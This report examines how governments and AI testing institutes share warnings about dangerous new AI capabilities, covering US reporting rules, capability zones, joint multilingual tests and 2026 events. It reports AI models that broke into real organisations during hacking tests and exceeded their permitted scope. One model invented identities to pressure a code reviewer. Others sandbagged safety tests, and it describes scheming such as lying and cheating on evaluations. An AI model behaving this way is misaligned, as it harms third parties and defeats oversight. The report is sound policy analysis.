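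A report about one model also does not stop other developers from building the same capability. O'Brien and colleagues expect the cost of matching a given capability to keep falling, so restricting the first model delays wider access without preventing it. The delay is useful only if defenders strengthen the likely targets in the meantime.

Defenses against biological threats can take much longer to develop than a software patch. In O'Brien and colleagues' other scenario, academics test a biological design tool before its release and find that it can design dangerous viruses. It can also design proteins that work like those of known pathogens but look different, so they evade the usual screening of DNA orders, which looks for similarity to known sequences. The responses include new screening methods, limits on who can use the tool, and work on vaccines. In the scenario, a much wider group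 of developers is forecast to have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, and new vaccines may well not be ready by then.

The finder's incentives differ too. An outsider who finds a software flaw usually has no stake in the product's sales, whereas the finder of a new AI capability is normally the model's developer, which may lose revenue if a report delays a release. Outside researchers could use the voluntary route, but most see a model only once it is on sale.

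The comparison with flaws makes AI look worse than it is in one respect, because defenders can only remove a flaw but can use a model that finds flaws to repair their own systems. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to report useful defensive abilities through the same clearinghouse, so a report could include an offer of help.

### The federal reporting rule and its end

The plan built on a reporting duty that already existed in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report to the government, including on the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry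 and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have required owners of very large computing clusters and AI developers to report quarterly and answer any questions BIS asked.

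The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published O'Brien and colleagues' plan, objected in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs. If the developer in the example had found the controller attacks just after filing a report, its next report would have been due about 13 weeks later, around the day the public heard. IAPS asked BIS to demand extra reports between the quarterly ones, accept voluntary reports from individual employees and outsiders, and consider becoming a clearinghouse itself. The first request seems the most important, because extra staff and better sorting don't help until a report arrives.

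The rule's legal basis was also weak. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the government had used the relevant section only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They doubted that section could support a complex reporting system with no end date, and wanted Congress to pass a law instead. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in June 2024 that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirements.

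According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his administration's first day. BIS had not yet finalized its proposed rule, and Congress had not passed a law to replace the order.

### What has replaced it

Part of the old system returned in voluntary form in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for this assessment during a model's development, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states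 that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

This improves on the 2023 order in one way, since the NSA looks at what a model can do instead of how much computation went into training it. But the new order covers only hacking, so it gives no guidance to a developer whose model could help design a biological virus. Developers also don't have to request an assessment.

The order also created a clearinghouse, but for a different kind of report. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, which collects software flaws from companies and agencies, checks them and coordinates repairs. It is part of the Treasury and was already operating when it was announced, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In the controller example, Gold Eagle could take in each flaw the model found. Its stated job does not include taking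 reports that a model can find and exploit such flaws, which would let other defenders prepare for flaws nobody has found yet.

Outsiders know little about how the voluntary scheme works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the scheme's framework in August but did not release it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the NSA might learn about a capability earlier and AISI later.

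The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A developer might hesitate to refuse after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That pressure may get the government more information than the order's wording suggests, but it depends on who is in office, and other countries cannot rely on it.

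### Reporting before the threshold

Some of O'Brien and colleagues' interviewees worried that a system built to catch sudden jumps would overlook dangers that grow in small steps. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose a way to report those steps. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They break a dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the final one requires. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that could lead to an accident.

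They then arrange the skills in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and the fact that people oversee it. Later, it can lie about its abilities or pretend to share its developers' aims. In the last zone, it can cheat on tests without anyone noticing.

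For the industrial controllers, the zones might look like this:

| Zone | What the model can do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Explain a controller's program |
| 2 | Exploit a known flaw in a controller |
| 3 | Find a new flaw |
| 4 | Turn a new flaw into an attack that works on test equipment |
| Red line | Attack a working plant without human help |

Companies would report each skill when they first detected it, before release. The reports would go to an AI safety institute, which has technical staff, does not compete with the companies and usually has no power to punish them. The EU's AI Office does have that power, so Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who receive reports from those who enforce the law. The closer a skill was to the red line, the more strictly the institute would protect the report, classifying it if necessary.

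At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to share details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Pistillo and Stix propose using the zones to define "as appropriate", and do not ask for a new law.

This approach would have notified an authority of the controller attacks at zone 3 or earlier, perhaps several model versions before day 0. But almost every current frontier model can explain a controller's program, so reports from zone 1 would be a nuisance. A model may also jump several zones between two tests, in which case the early reports and the late one would arrive together.

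The hardest part is showing that a skill is necessary. A model might reach the red line another way, for instance by tricking an engineer into giving it a password, without needing a new flaw. Pistillo and Stix offer their scheming chart only as an illustration, and someone would have to draw up and maintain a more complete one for each danger. Still, an imperfect list of warning signs would be better than waiting for the final result, provided nobody took the absence of reports as proof of safety.

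### Linking several countries' clearinghouses

O'Brien and colleagues leave open whether the American and British institutes should exchange test results, how the United States should obtain reports from abroad and share its own, and how to handle differences in national laws on intellectual property and privacy. The controller example gives some idea of what an international link would need.

Each country would have to name an office that could receive a warning at any time. Pistillo and Stix list safety institutes or similar bodies in ten places, including Kenya, Singapore and China. If every pair negotiated its own agreement, there would be 45, so a common set of terms would save a great deal of work. The offices would also need to agree on what "Act" or "high" means, and to use the same identification numbers for models. Otherwise an office could mistake two reports about one model for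 separate discoveries.

Someone must also decide when to share a report with other countries. Pistillo and Stix want institutes to alert one another whenever a model reaches one of the agreed zones, as long as the recipient can keep the information secure. This is more dependable than having officials decide case by case.

The version shared with other countries can contain much less than the original report. Pistillo and Stix point to the "tearline", a portion of an intelligence report that gives the substance without revealing the sources or methods. A tearline about the controllers might read: "An AI model can now disable the safety limits on controllers from these four manufacturers. Disconnect them from the internet where possible and expect patches within three months." A water company could act on this without knowing which developer was involved, but an institute that wanted to test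 its own country's models for the same ability would need more detail.

Reports shared abroad would also need legal protection. A company may report to an American clearinghouse because US law shields its trade secrets from public records requests, but that law does not bind a foreign ministry receiving the report. The sending office would need either the company's consent or the recipient's promise of equivalent protection. Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans could record that consent before a crisis, along with the foreign offices to contact.

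*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), the most detailed proposal of 2026, concentrates on secret information and calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center in the United States. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous outputs and new capabilities to the centre. In return, the government would share intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI and how, which O'Brien and colleagues' plan does not emphasise. The centre would also run classified tests, starting with biological risks because existing channels deal mainly with cyber threats. It would take no part in law enforcement or foreign intelligence collection, so that companies could report without inviting an investigation.

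Hersman identifies a legal problem that would be worse across borders. Export control laws restrict sharing information that could help someone build weapons, so a company that passes on a detailed finding may face civil or criminal penalties and is safer staying silent. Sending a full account of the controller attacks to a foreign institute might raise the same problem. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the law.

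Hersman thinks a single centre run jointly by several countries would be too complex and slow to negotiate, and prefers a network of national bodies. The network would build on the relationship between CAISI and AISI and could later include the rest of the Five Eyes. This is probably the quickest way to start, because these governments already exchange secrets. But Hersman expects the gap in knowledge between the United States and Britain and most other countries to grow, and such a network could widen it further. In the example, Britain might hear about the controllers on day 9, while Kenya, which has a safety institute but is outside the Five Eyes, would wait until day 90 unless someone were assigned to write it a tearline.

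## What national AI institutes and international bodies share today

Britain and Kenya both belong to a group of AI testing bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and sometimes test models together, but membership does not appear to oblige them to tell each other when a model reaches a new capability level. Wider bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the UN also gather information about AI. Most of them publish about once a year or depend on what companies and the press have already disclosed.

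### The Network and its members

The Network began with the Seoul Statement of May 2024, in which governments said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS, American officials announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the last member to join for now.

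The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024). The Network's mission statement (2024) described them as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety".

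The Network adopted its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change, the Network's new focus on the science of measuring AI, and Britain's new role as coordinator.

China is not a member of the Network, although it has bodies that do similar work. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study of 24 countries by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. If Chinese testers found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, they would have no way to report it through the Network. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is bilateral, so it does not connect China with the nine members other than the United States.

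### What members may tell each other

The closest partnership in the Network is probably the one between the American and British institutes, whose governments signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to exchange information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national law and their contracts allow.

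That wording is broad enough to cover a new capability, but it does not require either institute to report one. Suppose CAISI, the American institute, had tested the model that attacked industrial controllers in the earlier example. It could have told AISI, its British counterpart, on day 2 or waited until day 90 without breaking any promise in the summary.

The reference to contracts may matter because an institute usually needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and already had them with Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these agreements kept test results confidential, CAISI would need the company's permission before sharing them with AISI.

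CAISI may also lack information to share, because its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has only a consultative role under the June 2026 executive order. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the early access that developers give the government under the order will be used in CAISI's testing.

The European Union's AI Office can discuss methods freely in the Network, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules still apply there, so membership alone would not allow Kenya to receive confidential information.

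Neither the British summary of the memorandum nor the consensus and guidance that the Network published in 2026 contains a duty to notify other members. The Seoul Statement is a "Statement of Intent", according to its full title. The full memorandum or an unpublished agreement could contain such a duty, and other pairs of members may have their own terms. But a government outside such an arrangement cannot rely on it, and only a treaty or new national laws could give every member a right to be notified.

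### Three joint tests

Members have published the results of three joint tests. The third had two parts, which different institutes led.

| Test | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan |
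| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | One open-weight and one closed model | Whether AI agents behave safely in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two open models | Hacking exercises | United Kingdom, European Union, Australia |

The first test used easy public benchmarks because it was meant to check whether three institutes would get the same result from the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The institutes then exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason.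 After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions to see how much this would affect the score. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its prompt. The model scored 82.7 with the American prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to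 trick the model. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. A government whose citizens speak those languages could therefore underestimate its risk if it relied on a foreign report based on English tests. The figures come from a single run per language and a small pool of human checkers, so small differences between languages mean little.

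The third test covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. In the part on fraud and data leaks, one model behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35%. The best results in the earlier test of conversations were about 99%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* treats this gap only as a hint that agents are harder to make safe, because the two tests used different models and topics. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in about a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient. An institute that relied on automatic grading alone could therefore miss behaviour it should report.

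In the cybersecurity part, doubling the computing budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and later results from McFadyen and colleagues support this. The testers also found software faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some failures may have reflected the test setup more than the models' ability.

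The institutes learned a lot about testing from these exercises, but the exercises were a poor source of warnings about new capabilities. Anyone could already download the models tested in the first two, and the reports on the second and third do not link scores to named models. The United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

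Members also took part on unequal terms. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each of the ten institutes did in the three tests and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. In the third test, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing, translated and graded material in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the hacking attempts. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Adan and colleagues add that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the work alone. If it could not, Kenya would have to take a foreign warning on trust and could not tell whether another member's silence meant that a model was safe.

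### Why notification depends on shared measurement

Suppose the members agreed to notify one another whenever a model scored above 80 on the reading test. Based on the 2024 scores, the United States would have sent a notice about Llama 3.1, but Britain and Singapore would not have. The margins of error in the American and British tests were less than half a point, so chance does not explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. Reading comprehension is harmless, but a threshold for hacking or biology would have the same problem if each institute chose its own prompts and computing budget.

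A rule like this needs shared testing methods so that the recipient knows what a notice means and can take some reassurance from not getting one. Without shared methods, the absence of a notice might only mean that another country's testers did not try very hard. A developer could also cite whichever institute had produced the lowest score.

A single warning needs much less scientific agreement than a treaty threshold does. If testers watch a model switch off the safety limits on a real controller, they can describe what happened and how, and a foreign institute can try to repeat it. Unsettled science is therefore a weak reason to keep quiet about a clear demonstration, though it is a good reason not to write a numerical threshold into a treaty yet.

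The second *International AI Safety Report* points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform in safety tests, according to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Institutes that test such a model with the same method could therefore all reach the same wrong answer.

### What the Network has agreed so far

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus on testing that the members published in February 2026. For example, evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them. These practices would make it easier to judge a warning from another country.

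The members left five questions open: whether every test should start from a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what to prioritise when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, and what information evaluators should share. The last question is the most relevant to notification, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability may help someone else reproduce it.

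Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators be open about the purpose and method of a test but hold back sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or effective ways around a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the proposal. The approach seems sensible for publication, but a foreign institute that wanted to check a warning might need those details and would have to get them in confidence.

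*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026, is the Network's first full guidance document. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. Some of the advice would have helped in 2024. Evaluators should use a few test questions to explore how a model behaves, 70 to 80% of the full set to refine their prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. Otherwise they may tailor their prompts to the questions that determine that score. They should also record the model version, the company serving it and all the settings, so that two institutes with different scores can look for the cause.

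The guidance excludes most of the evidence a serious warning would rely on. It does not cover tests of agents in any depth, and it leaves out attempts to break safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. OpenAI, for example, relied partly on experts working with the model to confirm Astra's hacking ability. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, the step at which someone decides whether a score amounts to a dangerous capability. Members plan to work on agents next.

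The new name omits the word "safety", which could suggest a retreat from that goal. The founding members aimed to "advance AI safety", but the Network now talks about measurement, trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) goes further, describing CAISI's goal in the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those priorities might regard early knowledge of a new capability as an advantage to keep to itself.

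Several points count against this reading. The Network was already working on methods under its old name, and all three joint tests took place before the change. Members still run their own tests for dangerous abilities, as AISI does with its simulated company networks. A future notification rule would also need better measurement. The stronger criticism is that members have cooperated since 2024 without publicly committing to warn one another, under either name.

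### Yearly assessments and urgent warnings

The wider international bodies reach more countries than the Network, but the information they work from is mostly public or voluntary.

The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. According to the World Internet Conference, the framework proposes compatible items of information for each report while letting countries adapt them to their own rules. This would help two governments recognise when they are dealing with the same event, but someone still has to decide who receives each report and by when.

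The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which gathers press reports and sorts them automatically. It can be quick once a story is published, but it depends on journalists finding out first. The World Internet Conference warns that the number of records does not reliably show how often incidents happen, and that the monitor cannot replace the reporting systems authorities use to manage incidents.

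The G7's Hiroshima framework is a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe how they manage risk. The G7 countries updated it in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that discussions at the leaders' summit in Évian the next month covered incident sharing, but the texts the leaders adopted did not mention the Hiroshima process. A foreign government might learn from a company's account of its procedures whom to contact, but probably not what the company's next model can do.

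Two expert groups assess the state of AI for governments. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, came out in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every UN region, released its first report in July. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. They chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

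The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on July 6 and 7. All 193 member states could take part, including the many that have no AI institute. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity first may be reasonable for a government that could not test a model or patch its systems even if it received a warning.

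OpenAI's announcement about Astra came one month after the Geneva meeting. The next table shows when each body could first have dealt with it.

| Body | What it works from | First occasion after August 7, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD incident monitor | Press reports | Once the press covered the story, if the monitor counted it as a hazard |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Developers' voluntary reports | The developer's next report |
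| *International AI Safety Report* | Research and expert judgement | Early 2027, if full editions stay a year apart |
| UN scientific panel | Research and expert judgement | Its next annual report, in time for the May 2027 dialogue |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments' statements and public submissions | May 2027 |

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, eight months before the second dialogue. The panel will publish shorter briefs in the meantime, but the planned subjects are the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work.

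Yearly reports are slow because their authors have to weigh conflicting evidence and agree on what it shows. Weighing the evidence this way makes the reports useful for decisions such as how much to spend on cyber defence. A warning can consist of one uncertain fact, but it has to reach the right person within days. Assessments also go out of date quickly. The UN panel found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks about three to eight times as demanding by the time the next annual report appeared. As Tanner and colleagues summarise the panel's dilemma, policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act.

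The Global Dialogue may not become permanent. Participants in a July discussion described by Tanner and colleagues noted that its mandate covers only one more session, while the panel has a three-year term. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to set it up, with a provisional base in Shanghai. The World Internet Conference reports that the chair of the accompanying conference issued a statement calling for early warning of risks and international mechanisms for managing crises. No such mechanism has resulted yet.

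### How ready 24 countries are to report and share

An international warning also requires a national office to send it and another to receive it. The World Internet Conference's study, published in November 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to count the countries with such arrangements. Researchers looked for public evidence about 24 countries: 13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer. The sample includes the United States, China and eight of the Network's ten members, but not Kenya.

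The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and graded each country from S (the highest) to D on each one. They counted a grade of S or A as "relatively stable arrangements". To judge whether a country had acted on a rule, they looked for records of enforcement, exercises or responses since January 2024, so adopting the rule was not enough to earn that credit. They did not combine the grades into a ranking.

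| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |

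At least 13 of the 24 governments in the sample are well established in international mechanisms and attend the meetings, but only six or seven have a dependable way to pass on what they know. Around ten countries appear to have good arrangements for spotting risks but not for receiving incident reports from the people involved.

The count may overstate how widespread reporting is. The researchers credited France, Germany and Italy with EU rules that apply in all three, so a single law could account for up to three of the six countries. On the other hand, the study uses only public information, so it would miss warnings that intelligence services exchange in secret. The researchers stress that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. They also chose countries partly because information was available, and they do not extend the results to the rest of the world. Many countries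 outside the sample publish less and have fewer specialists, so they could easily be worse prepared.

The study recommends that countries name specialist contacts for cross-border cases and agree on deadlines and criteria for passing a report to a higher or foreign authority. These steps are cheap compared with building a testing institute, and a country without one could take them now.

The study's questions about reporting all concern incidents. They cover whether there is an official channel for reports and a legal duty to make them, whether near misses count, whether authorities pass information on, and whether they have handled real cases. A country could do well on all of these and still have no procedure for a capability warning like the one OpenAI gave on August 7.

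## Who was told in 2026: the Mythos release and the intrusions during AI tests

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was too good at finding software flaws. Anthropic picked the organisations that could use it. Over the following months, several developers and Britain's AISI discovered that models they were testing had acted against real organisations on the internet. One target was a health service run by the Australian government, which heard about it 83 days later from an email to a public inbox.

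### How Anthropic released Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. According to the software developer Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. No government is among the named members. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. The unofficial wiki mythos.one has a longer list, which includes Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them.

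Britain had access through AISI, which tested the model. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI published the results, so cyber agencies in any country could read an outside assessment of the model.

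Testing of the Firefox browser gives some idea of how useful access to Mythos Preview was. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the model helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox, while earlier testing with Anthropic's Claude Opus had found 22. The comparison is rough because 14 of the earlier 22 were serious, while the severity of the 271 was not disclosed.

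| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use or assess the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Glasswing members |
| By May | AISI publishes its test results | AISI, besides the members |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gets Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards; trusted partners get Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw both | Neither model is available |
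| June 30 | Anthropic restores access after an agreement with the government | As before June 12 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 is available to approved customers | US organisations only |

The June 9 and September entries come from mythos.one, so they are less certain than the others. If they are right, Glasswing members had nine weeks to use the preview before Anthropic released a related model to the public. Other organisations had as much warning but had to prepare without the preview.

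Hersman describes the June withdrawal as improvised, with no standard process for the government and the company to follow and no agreed version of the facts. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying it was triggered by a narrow way around the model's safeguards that did not work generally. The models were unavailable for 18 days. A foreign organisation that had begun to rely on them would also have lost access, through a decision in which its own government had no say.

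Hersman says Mythos prompted new government directives on cyber threats. A presidential memorandum of June 5 gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with companies to share threat intelligence and jointly test models. The executive order on frontier models, also from June, created the voluntary scheme in which the NSA assesses a model's hacking ability. These measures could give the US government earlier notice of future models like Mythos, but they are not designed to inform other governments.

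Organisations outside the United States seem to have had less access over time. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), a foreign bank or hospital could not get Mythos 5.1 in September even if it passed Anthropic's checks. Some British commentators were already uneasy in May, although their country's institute had tested the preview. The Wired-Gov commentary asks how Britain can limit its strategic dependence and remain capable in cyber defence.

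### Whether a company should choose whom to warn

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that repairs to widely used software protect people who were never told about the model. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, users in Kenya get the same update as users in California. AWS hosted the model, and its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that the two companies gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people. A developer can also draw up a list of recipients in days, while a public body might take months, long enough for open-weight models to catch up.

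Four employees of Comcast, an American cable and internet company, argue for public rules in a piece published by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They point out that power grids, telephone networks and factories run on different software, and that no AI company knows all of it, so a company that decides alone who gets access may leave out an entire industry. Organisations that are refused access also cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or a poor relationship with the developer, and competitors that have access may gain a commercial advantage.

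The proposed rules would state who is eligible, what participants must do with the model, how access widens over time, who coordinates the process and who enforces it. The paper compares this to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the procedure is public even while the flaws are secret. According to the paper, existing bodies could run the scheme without a licensing law.

Comcast would probably benefit from such rules, but the argument about missing industries is still sound. It also applies to countries, since an American developer is unlikely to know which software runs Nairobi's water supply. The proposal would do little about that because every coordinating body it suggests is American.

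Much of the disagreement is about access. Developers have good reason to limit it, because each additional user could misuse the model or let someone steal it. But warning 50 governments that a model can find flaws in every major browser is hardly riskier than warning five, and Anthropic announced that ability publicly on April 7. It seems reasonable for a company to choose its first testers when time is short, as long as it warns governments generally and public rules govern who gets access next.

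### The intrusions during tests

Developers usually test a model's hacking ability with some safeguards off, to see the most it can do. In 2026, several of these tests affected real systems.

The best-known intrusion during an AI test was into Hugging Face. The main attack took place on July 8–13, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack and went public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had also told law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

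OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on July 19, it found evidence the next day that its own models were the attackers, and it announced this on July 21. American police may therefore have heard about the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's statement does not mention notifying any government. A week later, the company added that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners.

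The intrusion also revealed new information about the models' capabilities. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company concluded that the hacking skills seen in tests also worked in the real world. Other governments learned these facts only because the models had attacked someone.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that US state laws may not have required OpenAI to report even the attack. The attack did not cause the kinds of harm those laws cover, and an authority often could not judge whether the clause on deception applied until it had received a report. They would base reporting on how much the government or the public could learn from an event, so reportable events would include unexpected signs of advanced ability in cyber or biology. This would make incident reporting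 much more like capability notification.

OpenAI's announcement quickly prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23 and had found three intrusions by the next day, the earliest from April. A mistake in the set-up had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The account does not mention telling a government.

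The search had missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the January case on September 9 and changed its explanation of the others. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. A government that had read only the July account would have worried mostly about badly configured tests.

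AISI is the only tester known to have promptly told a government about its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. Between July 25 and 28, models took 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a model tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

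AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Briefing them was easier for AISI than for a company, since AISI is part of the British government. AISI told GitHub, the American platform hosting the project, before it published. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the publication to August 4. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

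Meta and Google confirmed intrusions too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

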